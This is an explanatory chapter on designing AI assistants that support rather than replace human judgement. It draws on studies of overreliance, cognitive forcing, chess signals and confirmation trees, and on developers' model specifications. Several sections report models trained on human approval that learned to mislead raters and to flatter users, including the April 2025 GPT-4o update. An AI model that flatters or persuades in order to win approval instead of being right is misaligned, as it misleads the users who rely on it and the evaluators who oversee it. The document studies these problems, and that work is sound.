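Most assistants give the same kind of help with every case, including those where the user would do better alone. In Moehring's study, for example, radiologists were less accurate with the AI than without it when its assessment was uncertain, so hiding uncertain assessments might have helped them.

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used software to learn when and how to help. Participants read about fictitious patients and chose a suitable form of exercise for each. The software could show a recommendation with an explanation, show only the explanation, offer both at the click of a button, or show nothing.

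The software first chose among these options at random while 142 people worked through a series of patients. The researchers recorded the circumstances of each decision, such as how confident the AI was, and measured each person's Need for Cognition, a stable personality trait that reflects how willing someone is to do demanding mental work voluntarily. The Q-learning algorithm then estimated the eventual reward from each kind of help in each set of circumstances. The resulting policy, or set of rules, picks the option with the highest estimate. This is "offline" reinforcement learning because the algorithm learns from recorded decisions and doesn't experiment on new users.

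The policy depends on what the researchers reward. They trained one policy to maximise correct decisions and another to maximise people's scores on questions they answered after the help ended. They tested the policies on 316 people and again on 964.

| | Policy trained for accuracy | Policy trained for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with help | More accurate than with the other policies and ordinary AI support, in both experiments | Less accurate than with the accuracy policy |
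| Learning | No consistent difference between the two policies | Better than the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only for people low in Need for Cognition |

The accuracy policy even produced synergy in many cases, according to Harvard's engineering school. The learning result is much weaker and may have been a fluke, since it didn't recur in the second experiment, which was three times as large.

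Buçinca and colleagues give two reasons why learning was harder to improve. First, the algorithm got less feedback on learning, which was measured only by the later questions, than on accuracy, which was measured at every decision. Second, none of the four kinds of help reliably teaches people, so even a perfect policy would have had no good option to choose. A bank could use this method to make its officers' decisions more accurate, but there is no good evidence yet that it would make them better at the job.

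The method also has practical drawbacks. A bank would have to assign help to officers at random for a while to collect the data, and might have to start again if it replaced the model or began lending to different customers. Officers might object to software that gives them less help because of their answers to a personality questionnaire.

### When the help appears

The team has to decide whether people should think about a problem before the assistant helps. Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements, and psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that people rarely weigh each suggestion and its explanation, and instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. An interruption might make them look at the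 particular case.

The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, suggested replacements. The experiment had six conditions, and the last three in the table are the forcing designs.

| Condition | What people saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | Only the meal |
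| Explanation | The AI's suggestions and reasons, immediately |
| Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure |
| On demand | The suggestions and reasons only if they clicked a button |
| Update | The suggestions and reasons after giving their own answer, which they could then change |
| Wait | The suggestions and reasons after 30 seconds |

People overrelied on the AI significantly less with the forcing designs than with the two that showed advice immediately. But they still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have done better without the AI.

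The designs that reduced overreliance the most also got the worst ratings for ease of use, liking and trust. The benefit was greater for people high in Need for Cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, but those who dislike it probably need the interruption most.

Forcing also takes time on every case, including those the system gets right. A 30-second wait on each file would take half an hour a day from an officer who handles 60. If she is asked for her own answer first, she might then defend it against good advice, as most people in Berger and colleagues' data did.

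The three forcing designs change when advice appears but don't guide what people think about. This is a bigger limitation with newer assistants, which often present a multi-step plan and then a long draft based on it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested requiring people to answer questions about the plan before giving a verdict on the draft. Each of 214 participants reviewed five pieces of AI writing, such as a summary of product reviews and tidied-up council minutes. Three of the five plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft.

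One group had to pick a step in the AI's plan and state the assumptions behind it. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

The assumptions group judged the drafts most accurately and missed the fewest errors, but it did significantly better only than the what-if group, not than people who had no question to answer. The groups were also smaller than they should have been. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, but 60 finished in the "Proceed" group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If less motivated people gave up, the assumptions group would have looked better even if the question didn't help.

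A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It puts the odds of an accurate verdict 55% lower with the assumptions question than with no question. But it also implies that people did better on the drafts with planted errors, whereas the raw scores show they did worse. The most likely explanation is that the analysis predicted mistakes instead of correct verdicts. If so, it agrees with the raw scores and suggests that the assumptions question helped. Unless the researchers confirm this, the experiment supports asking about assumptions rather than what-ifs, but is only weak evidence that asking either question is better than asking none.

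Interviews with another 12 people suggest how such questions might work. People who had gone straight to the draft had to look at the plan, and many went back to source material they had skipped. The assumptions question also seems to add fairly little work, as people found it less demanding than answering both questions, and overall workload didn't differ significantly between the groups.

### Telling people what to do or where to look

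A fraud detector can recommend that a bank employee block a payment, or it can flag the payment for review. To compare these two kinds of help, researchers need advice that is almost always right. Otherwise, any harm they find might come from bad advice rather than from the kind of help. Chess suits this comparison because programs play far better than people and can measure the quality of every move.

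INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 players from 55 countries, ranging from amateurs to professionals and including 36 with official master titles. Stefanos Poulidis's CV lists the underlying working paper as *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), by Poulidis, Ge, Bastani and Bastani.

The players competed in full games. In some, the AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments (an action signal). In others, it told them only that the moment was critical (an attention signal). In the rest, they had no help.

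| | Shown the best move | Told only that the position was critical |
|---|---|---|
| Move at the critical moment | Large improvement | Smaller improvement |
| Later moves without help | More mistakes and slower decisions | Stronger play |
| Overall, compared with no help | Better | Better |

So even perfect advice had a drawback, which appeared once the advice stopped. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. They think being told what to play interrupted the players' thinking and left them unprepared for what came next. One player admitted, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

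Laziness may not be the only cause. The best move can lead to a position the player would never have chosen and doesn't understand. As Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, such a move is best only if the player follows it up correctly. Suppose one move wins 90% of the time with perfect play afterwards but 45% of the time for this player, while a simpler move wins 70% of the time with perfect play and 60% for this player. A strong program would recommend the first move, even though this player would win more often with the second. Narayanan and colleagues propose recommending moves according to how the person is likely to continue. Similarly, a treatment that works only with daily blood tests may be the wrong recommendation for a clinic that can't do them.

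The two explanations suggest different remedies. If players stop thinking, the AI should withhold the answer, and if they end up in positions they don't understand, it should recommend moves they can handle. An attention signal addresses both problems, because the player has to find a move herself and will probably find one she understands.

Attention signals help most when people can find a good move once they know to look for it. For expert players, these signals gave more than 70% of the benefit of being shown the best move. Novices gained less and often needed more explicit help. Similarly, highlighting a payslip may be enough for an experienced loan officer, but a trainee may need to be told what is wrong with it.

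Attention signals also take time to act on, so they are a poor choice in an emergency, such as the INSEAD article's example of a pilot who must change course at once to avoid a collision. The signals also depend on the system detecting what matters. A chess program misses few critical positions, but a less reliable system would miss more, and people may take the absence of a signal as reassurance, as the students in Skitka's flight simulator seem to have done.

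The harm from action signals depends on how often people have to decide without them. A chess player who had help on every move would never make the unaided moves where the harm appeared. A loan officer whose system scores every application is closer to that position, although she would still have to decide without help when the system couldn't score a case.

### Advisers that analyse or object

An assistant can also lay out the considerations and leave the conclusion to the user. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of adviser. The recommender gave an answer and highlighted the words for and against it. The analyser highlighted evidence for and against every possible answer and marked the two most likely. The devil's advocate highlighted evidence against the answer the person had just given and suggested an alternative, even when the AI agreed with the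 person.

The 140 participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, a task on which people working alone were right about 80% of the time. They answered first, then saw the AI's help and could change their answer. Three of the six groups had an AI that was right 90% of the time, and the other three had one that was right 65% of the time. The researchers told participants which AI they had.

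| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Highest with the recommender | Highest with the analyser, but significantly higher only than with the devil's advocate |
| Overreliance | Lower with the devil's advocate than with the analyser | Higher with the recommender than with the other two |
| Underreliance | Lowest with the recommender | Higher with the devil's advocate |

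When the AI is better than its users, withholding its answer deprives them of useful information. The analyser did best with an AI that was worse than its users, but a team with such an AI should first ask whether people need it. The overreliance result for the better AI is also uncertain, because that AI was wrong on only two of the 20 items.

A more basic flaw of the devil's advocate is that it objects every time, so its objections give no information about whether the person is wrong. If she is right 80% of the time, 80% of the objections are to correct answers. Suppose instead that the 90% accurate AI objected only when it disagreed. On yes-or-no questions, if their errors were unrelated, the AI would be right and she would be wrong in 18% of cases, and she would be right and the AI wrong in 8%. About 69% of its objections would then be justified, so she would have good reason to take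 them seriously.

Another way to provoke disagreement is to make the assistant openly partisan. In *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust*, 2,500 people evaluated information with help from versions of GPT-4o that had different political leanings. People with a partisan assistant performed better, engaged more and showed less bias than people with a neutral one. The benefits were greater when the assistant's views opposed the participant's.

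A partisan assistant may improve people's performance because they know which way it leans and can allow for that, whereas a neutral tone gives them no position to argue against. But people trusted the partisan assistants less and underestimated how much they helped, while overestimating how much the neutral ones did. Seeing two assistants, with leanings on either side of the person's own, closed the gap between perceived and actual improvement.

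The two-assistant version is safer to deploy, because people who could pick a single partisan assistant would probably pick one that agreed with them and lose much of the benefit. But it gives people twice as much to read. Political slant is also an obvious source of disagreement when people judge public claims, while a radiologist looking at an X-ray has no equivalent. The closest option in radiology would be to present arguments for two different diagnoses. Recchia and colleagues did this with possible answers, but found no clear gain in overall accuracy.

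### Who settles a disagreement

In all of these designs, the person who receives the advice decides what to do with it. In what Berger and colleagues call a hybrid confirmation tree, the person and the AI instead answer separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement.

For yes-or-no questions, this gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person only has to vote when the first two votes differ. Using q1 and q0 for one unaided person's accuracy when the system is right and wrong, and assuming that the two people's errors are otherwise unrelated:

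Tree's accuracy when the system is right = 1 − (1 − q1)²

Tree's accuracy when the system is wrong = q0²

The tree needs only one of the two people to be right when the system is right, but both when the system is wrong, so it catches fewer of the system's errors than one person working alone. This is why, in Berger and colleagues' study, the tree was about 17 points less accurate than unaided people on the cases the AI got wrong, although it beat ordinary AI advice overall.

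The tree's overall advantage depends on how badly people use advice. In Berger and colleagues' data, a tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, while people who received the same correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time. The invented loan officer is much more receptive and corrects 85% of her wrong answers after correct advice. Unaided, she is right on 73.5% of the cases the system gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. With two officers like her, the tree would be right on 93% and 25% of those cases, or 82.8% overall. This is slightly below the 84.6% she achieves with advice, though the tree catches a few more of the system's errors (25% compared with 20%).

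The tiebreaker's skill matters a lot. In five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues could sort people by unaided accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points the tree gained or lost compared with giving the first person AI advice.

| First person | Weak tiebreaker | Average tiebreaker | Strong tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Average | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Strong | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

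A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge every case and save its best diagnosticians for the disagreements. The tree also did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and about the same in two. It did worse in three, all on fake hotel reviews. A vote doesn't help much there because two of the three voters are close to guessing, with unaided people right only 51% of the time.

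The tree's main drawback is the extra labour. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the first person has to work through every case without help, so it doesn't save the time that an assistant can. In return, everyone keeps practising unaided, which ought to protect their skills, though nobody has yet tested whether it does. Berger and colleagues calculated their results by pairing answers that people had already given separately, so the tiebreakers didn't know they were settling a dispute. In a real hospital, a colleague who knew might be reluctant to side with the machine against a junior doctor.

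The tree also changes who has control. The first person's judgement always counts, because her agreement with the system is enough to settle a case. But she can't overrule the system by herself, which may frustrate an officer who is certain that a score is wrong.

### Why people's preferences are a poor guide

A team could avoid all these choices by letting users pick the help they want. Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani tested this in *AI-Enabled Chess Training* with more than 200 chess-club students over 12 weeks. Every student played against a program matched to their level and received an alert when a position contained an important opportunity. After they moved, the program confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them what they had missed and why. Half the students also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted.

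Students without the button improved by 64% and those with it by 30%. The loss was concentrated where students asked for help with positions that were difficult but within their reach, which teach the most. Students with the button also played fewer training games, so part of the difference may come from practising less rather than from learning less in each game. The experiment had no group that trained without AI, so it can't show how much the alerts contributed.

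A second article in INSEAD Knowledge reports that the students were fully aware that they relied on the AI too much but kept using it more over time. Warning them would therefore probably have achieved little. In the exercise experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, people low in Need for Cognition had the opposite problem and rarely asked for help when they had to click for it. How often people ask for help seems to depend more on their habits than on how much they need it.

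People also misjudge help after using it. Those who answered both of Ghosh and colleagues' questions rated them the most helpful, although the combination didn't significantly reduce overreliance. People overrated the neutral assistants and gave the lowest ratings to the forcing designs that protected them best. One reason is that they feel the effort immediately but may never learn of the mistake it prevented. Buçinca and colleagues cite a similar result from teaching, where students thought they learned more from easy, passive lessons but did better after demanding, active ones.

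People's preferences are sometimes a good guide. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, people tended to have a better experience with the adviser that suited the AI's accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told them how accurate it was. Teams also need to consider what their staff dislike, because people who resent a step will learn to click through it. A team could compromise by using forcing only where a mistake would be serious. If a bank imposed the 30-second wait on the riskiest tenth of an officer's 60 files, she would lose three minutes a day instead of 30. The bank would still need to compare how many planted errors she catches in the first week and after several months, because she may use the pause to think at first but later use it to check her phone.

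## Training the assistant to support the user's judgement

A 30-second wait changes when the loan officer sees the advice, but not the advice itself. If her assistant is a conversational model, the way it answers also matters. Suppose she writes that an applicant's income looks fine and asks whether to approve the loan. The model could agree, point out that a payslip doesn't match the bank statement, say that it can't tell, or ask what she made of the statement. The interface would be the same in each case, but the reply would greatly affect how much she thought about the file.

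The LSAT experiment showed that a model's explanations can affect how many of its errors people catch. A bank can redesign its own screens, but many of the model's tendencies come from its developer's training, part of which rewards answers that people approve of.

### How training on approval can go wrong

A developer first trains a language model to predict text. This gives the model a lot of knowledge but doesn't make it a good assistant, so the developer usually goes on to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. In the standard version, the scores predict people's choices as follows:

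Chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r of A − r of B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that score higher.

The formula contains no term for whether an answer is correct. Correctness raises the score only if the people comparing the answers notice it, and they may also like answers that agree with them, look complete or sound sure. (Developers use other signals too, such as whether a program passes its tests, so approval is only part of the training.)

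This can favour the wrong model. In a hypothetical example, raters approve or reject each answer, and the developer can choose between two ways to improve the original model.

| Model | Answers that are right | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Overall approval | Approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 85% | 40% | 71.5% | 17% |
| More accurate | 80% | 85% | 40% | 76% | 11% |
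| More persuasive | 70% | 90% | 65% | 82.5% | 24% |

Training on approval would favour the persuasive model without anyone intending it, although that model is right no more often than the original. Raters would also catch only 35% of its errors, compared with 60% of the original's.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment that found this effect. The researchers trained models on reading questions and programming problems using an imperfect reward, then gave people a few minutes to judge whether each output was correct. People accepted more outputs after the models were trained this way, but the models were not right more often. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

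To test whether the imperfect reward was the cause, the researchers repeated the training with a perfect one, which the model earned only by answering a reading question correctly or writing a program that passed every test. Accuracy rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than with the imperfect reward.

People became more confident and better calibrated on the programming problems, but they often answered "unsure" on the reading questions because the training had not rewarded the model for explaining itself well. So rewarding correctness reduces the misleading effect, but it doesn't guarantee that people can tell when the model is right. A developer who compared versions by approval alone might also have overlooked the more accurate one.

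The models in that experiment are now old, but part of the problem applies to any model. A developer can reward correct answers only where it has an answer key. It has none for a quarrel with a colleague or a choice of career, so it has more reason to reward the answers people like in those cases.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's own published rules prohibited such behaviour. OpenAI withdrew the update and gave an explanation that the programmer Willison called "relatively thin". In a later, much more detailed explanation, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

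### What flattery does to people's judgement

Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree too readily "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than human advisers did, even when the user mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone.

The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one, participants talked to a model about a real conflict from their own lives. Those whose model was sycophantic became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

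These experiments had no correct answers to check people's judgements against, and some participants may have been in the right. The experiments show that flattery changes people's judgements, but not how often it makes them wrong. They also measured whether people were willing to come back, which is weaker evidence of dependence than following them for several months would be.

We can still work out why flattery makes advice less useful. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that she behaved well in an argument. A frank adviser would take her side 80% of the time if she had and 30% if she hadn't, so the adviser's support should raise her confidence to 73%. A sycophantic adviser would take her side 90% of the time if she had and 80% if she hadn't, so its support should raise her confidence to only 53%. But she sees just one reply, which might be word for word the same from either adviser,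 so she can't easily tell which figure applies.

If developers train on ratings from people like these participants, they will make their models more sycophantic. Users who dislike sycophancy can't easily correct it through their ratings, because they would first have to notice it.

### What developers ask of their models

Some developers now publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and these cover more than harmful requests. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which covers its general-access Claude models, Anthropic says it wants Claude to encourage independent thinking, to be wary of promoting its own views and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they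 want to improve.

Under this rule, the model can normally just answer, and it should teach when there is some sign that the user wants to learn. The hard part is guessing what the user would endorse on reflection. A loan officer would probably be happy to rely on Claude to calculate monthly repayments. She might feel differently about relying on it to spot forged payslips if she knew that she was getting worse at spotting them herself, but she may not realise this.

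OpenAI has had a similar aim since at least the February 2025 version of its rules. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced that version, the company wrote that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions". It revised the rules in October 2026 and made human agency one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

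*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage that comes closest to addressing the choice between answering and teaching. OpenAI writes that a model optimised for "immediate approval" fails people where they need it most, but that a model that privately decides what they "really" want risks paternalism. Its example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made.

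This gives the model a fairly clear role when it expects the user to regret something. It gives less guidance on how to help a trainee who needs a report by five o'clock but would also benefit from writing it herself. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revision is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is arguably one of the examples with an obvious answer, since most people would welcome a warning.

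According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the model also shouldn't flatter people by telling them what it thinks they want to hear. It can argue for one side if asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style can adapt to what people prefer. Even if many people prefer a confident tone, the model should still make its doubts clear, because OpenAI treats being truthful about uncertainty as part of honesty.

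Microsoft has concentrated on a different kind of control, people's power over the system. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft that is meant to keep humans in meaningful control of very advanced AI and to guide model development from 2027. According to THE Journal's September 2026 report, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* ranks human control above capability and finishing a task, and requires models to accept being shut down. But an officer who can stop her assistant at any moment may still sign whatever it recommends, so the power to shut a model down doesn't determine whether it should answer her question or help her work it out.

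### One question answered in two ways

Suppose a bank requires borrowers to take home at least €2,500 a month. An applicant's payslips show €2,700, but the bank statements show only €2,300 a month arriving from the employer. The officer has read the payslips, tells the model that the income looks fine, and asks if she can approve the loan.

In the first version, the model replies, "Yes, you've read this correctly. The payslips show a steady €2,700 a month, which is comfortably above the €2,500 minimum. You can approve it." Its description of the payslips is accurate, and the officer can move on to the next file.

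In the second version, it replies: "I wouldn't approve it yet. The payslips show €2,700 a month, but the statements show €2,300 coming in from the employer, which is below your minimum. I can't tell why. The employer may pay part of the salary into another account, or someone may have altered the payslips. Could you ask for statements from any other accounts?"

The second reply still answers her question in its first sentence. She can check the reason by looking at two documents. The model expresses doubt only about the one thing it doesn't know, so she can see what to ask for. She can still approve the loan if she knows something that isn't in the file, such as a housing allowance the employer pays separately.

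A rater who hadn't opened the statements might well prefer the first reply, because it is friendlier and lets her finish. To reward the second reply, the developer would need raters who had the whole file and enough time to read it, or a set of files with known discrepancies.

The second reply is better only because the two documents differ. If they matched, the model should just agree and give the figures. An assistant that objected to every file would be like the devil's advocate that Ma and colleagues tested.

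If the officer had said she was in training, the model could ask her to compare the payslips with the statements instead of pointing out the discrepancy. This would take her a few minutes longer, but she might then remember to make the comparison when no model was available. Only a withdrawal test could show whether she did.

### Testing models against these aims

*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents OpenAI's revised rules as a description of how the company wants its models to behave, but states that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" them. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, advises teams that they can find out how well the models comply only by using them in practice.

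*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants for six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. It uses language models to simulate users' requests, check that the requests are suitable and grade the assistants' replies.

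The assistants' support for agency was low to moderate and varied widely between developers and between behaviours. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. Someone choosing a model for advice on personal decisions might care more about that score than the total. Models that were more capable or better at following instructions didn't consistently score higher, so developers can't assume that support for agency will improve as models do.

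The benchmark costs little to rerun, which matters because companies update their models often. But its users are simulated, and its grader is a model that may share the blind spots of the models it grades. It also measures what assistants write but not how it affects users, so a model could score well by adding a paragraph that encourages users to learn, even if every user skips it.

Some of these behaviours are desirable only for some users, so a bank could add a test with pairs of requests. In half of the pairs, an officer inclined to approve a file and another inclined to refuse it would submit the same file. The model should give both the same verdict, and the share of pairs in which the verdict changes to suit the officer is a simple measure of sycophancy. In the other half, one officer would say that she wants to learn and the other that she is in a hurry. The replies to these two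 should differ, so a model would fail if it quizzed both officers or gave both a bare verdict.

### Judgement handed over in real conversations

Researchers can also look at what people ask for when nobody has set them a task. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using an automated, privacy-preserving method to find those that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions.

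In one of the researchers' examples of delegation, a person asked whether to apply for a job, what to write in the cover letter, what to wear to the interview and whether to follow up afterwards. In another, a professional asked over eight messages whether to send a client an update, whether to send it on Wednesday or Thursday, and whether to send it at 11am or 3pm. This person wanted the model's confirmation because "my gut keeps telling me otherwise". The researchers rated this as substantial delegation on their scale and would have rated it severe if more had been at stake.

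Severe cases of any type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They were much more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle, and the overall risk increased over the period studied. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. This fits the flattery experiments, and it means that developers who train on ratings could make such conversations more common.

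A rare problem can still affect many people. As an invented example, if a service had 100 million conversations a day and one in 2,000 was severe, 50,000 would be severe each day. Rare problems are also hard to count, because an automated classifier's false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases.

Transcripts also leave out important information. In another of the researchers' examples, a user had the model write a 300-word work email, called it perfect and came back ten minutes later with the next one. She may have stopped thinking about what to tell colleagues, but she may equally know exactly what she wants to say and dislike typing. The transcript doesn't show whether she edited the email before sending it or what she would have written alone. The researchers therefore measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Their data also come from one company's consumer product,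 and people may use an assistant quite differently at work.

Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in its model's side of such conversations. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, in a passage that Willison quotes, reports sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and describes these two subjects as exceptions. In both, people often want support, and the model usually gets only one side of the story. A high rate of sycophancy is therefore a reason to be careful with the advice, but it doesn't measure how many people acted on it.

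### Is it paternalistic to hold back an answer?

An officer who asks for an answer and gets a question back may feel patronised. She may be an expert with 20 files left, or have no interest in learning this part of the job. When the model is more accurate than she is, withholding its answer can also lead to a worse decision, as it did in the experiment by Ma and colleagues.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a related argument for limiting what its models decide on people's behalf. It explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A model that decided which skills its users should keep would raise the same concern on a smaller scale.

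This charge of paternalism concerns hints and questions given in place of an answer. A model that states its doubts, gives a reason the user can check or tells her that she is wrong gives her more information than a bare verdict would, and she can ignore it.

The best reply to the charge of paternalism is that the model can follow the user's own stated aim. BYU's *Example AI personalization or system prompt faculty* is a set of standing instructions that a university teacher can give to an assistant. Under these instructions, the assistant should provide options, drafts and scaffolding but "not final authority", and should invite the teacher to evaluate, revise or reject whatever it produces. An assistant that follows them is not being paternalistic, because the teacher chose to be helped in this way.

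People's aims can conflict, however. An officer may say on Monday that she wants to learn, then ask on Thursday for a straight answer. The model could remind her once of what she said and answer if she still wants it to. This would fit OpenAI's guidance on raising considerations without deciding for the user. A reminder may not achieve much, judging by the chess students who knew they relied on the AI too much. Some people might prefer a model that holds them to their earlier instruction, but it would then have to refuse a clear request from the same person.

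Most users never state an aim, so the assistant's default matters more than the exceptions. For a working professional, the best default seems to be an answer followed by a reason she can check. The reason takes her a few seconds to read, and she can ask for more explanation or for practice questions. The balance is different for a student doing homework, and a school may reasonably set the default itself.

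The interests of people other than the user also count. The loan applicant has an interest in whether the loan officer looks at the file, but no say in how the officer's assistant behaves. If the bank has the model ask for the officer's view on the riskiest applications before giving its own, the purpose is to protect the applicant and the bank, so the objection that this is paternalistic doesn't apply.

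## When the system judges better than the person

Asking for the officer's view on the riskiest applications protects applicants only if her view improves the decisions. If the system alone would do better than she does with its help, her involvement lowers accuracy, and some applicants get a wrong decision as a result. This happens often. Synergy was negative on average in both of Vaccaro and colleagues' analyses, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters scored about ten points lower than the better AI would have scored alone.

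### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study that found a much wider gap between system and person. The study, published in *Science* in October 2026, tested MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work together like a panel of doctors. The system starts with limited information about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive.

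EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard simulated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% of the time without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

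In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) criticised an earlier version of this research because the physicians couldn't use search engines or consult colleagues. Reference materials closed only 14 points of a 61-point gap. But the physicians still worked alone, and Fox News (2026) points out in *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* that they were not a team of specialists, which a hospital might well assemble for a case this hard.

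The study also didn't test physicians who had the system's help, so it doesn't show whether MAI-DxO, which did better than physicians alone, would do better than physicians who used it. A physician who copied every answer would score 83%, and one who overrode the system could score more or less. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston that will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. As EconoTimes describes it, that study won't have an assisted group either.

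The scores suggest that a physician would find it hard to improve on the system. If her errors were unrelated to the system's, then in 304 cases the system would be right and she would be wrong about 161 times, and the reverse would happen about 19 times. When only one of them was right, it would be the system 89% of the time, so she would need a very good reason to overrule it.

Most gaps between system and person are smaller. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. On the same assumption, the physician would be right in 38% of such disagreements, so even a modest amount of extra information could justify an override.

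### The case for letting the system decide

A patient with a rare disease wants the right diagnosis and may not care who makes it. If a hospital knows that its physicians make more wrong diagnoses when they override the system, it will have a hard time explaining to that patient why they should keep overriding it. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports a general version of this argument. Its supporters think it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, to keep people in charge of something like curing diseases or preventing disasters after AI has proved to be better at it. They compare this to driving, which they think people should do far less, if at all, once statistics show that autonomous vehicles are safer.

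There are also practical arguments against having physicians review every diagnosis. They can spend the time with patients instead. A hospital can test a system on thousands of old cases before using it, which it can't do with a new physician. And a reviewer who catches very few errors may do harm by making everyone else feel safe. For example, a hospital might put up with a mediocre system because "a doctor checks everything".

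The main weakness of the case is that test scores may not carry over to real work. Margondai and colleagues list several reasons, including test questions that appeared in the training data and developers who grade their own products. MAI-DxO's score comes from a simulation that didn't measure patients' outcomes. These are good reasons to test a system in a hospital before relying on it, but they aren't evidence that adding a physician would improve its decisions.

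### What the person is there to do

Each of the usual reasons for keeping a person gives her a particular job. An organisation can check whether she does it.

The person's most obvious job is to catch errors that the system can't catch itself. A physician can see that a patient looks much sicker than the record suggests. Margondai and colleagues also argue that human experts are usually better than AI models at recognizing the limits of their competence, although much of their evidence comes from 2025 or earlier and the models have improved a lot since. But people who could catch such errors may not do so in practice. Shi and colleagues' raters were right on many items that the model got wrong, but on fewer of those items once they had its help. The health workers in Nigeria were only slightly better than chance at choosing which advice to follow. A hospital should therefore measure how many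 errors its physicians catch when they can see the system's answer, because that is how they will work.

People might also notice when conditions change and the system fails in an obvious way, such as a scanner that produces blank images, but they are much less likely to notice if it just becomes a bit worse. Suppose its error rate for self-employed applicants rises from 5% to 15%, and an officer sees ten of them a month. Even if she recognised every error, she would see about three every two months instead of one. A team that checked 1,000 such applications from across the bank would see about 150 errors instead of 50. The bank needs people to watch for this kind of change, but they should probably be analysts who check a random sample of cases, not officers with a veto over each one.

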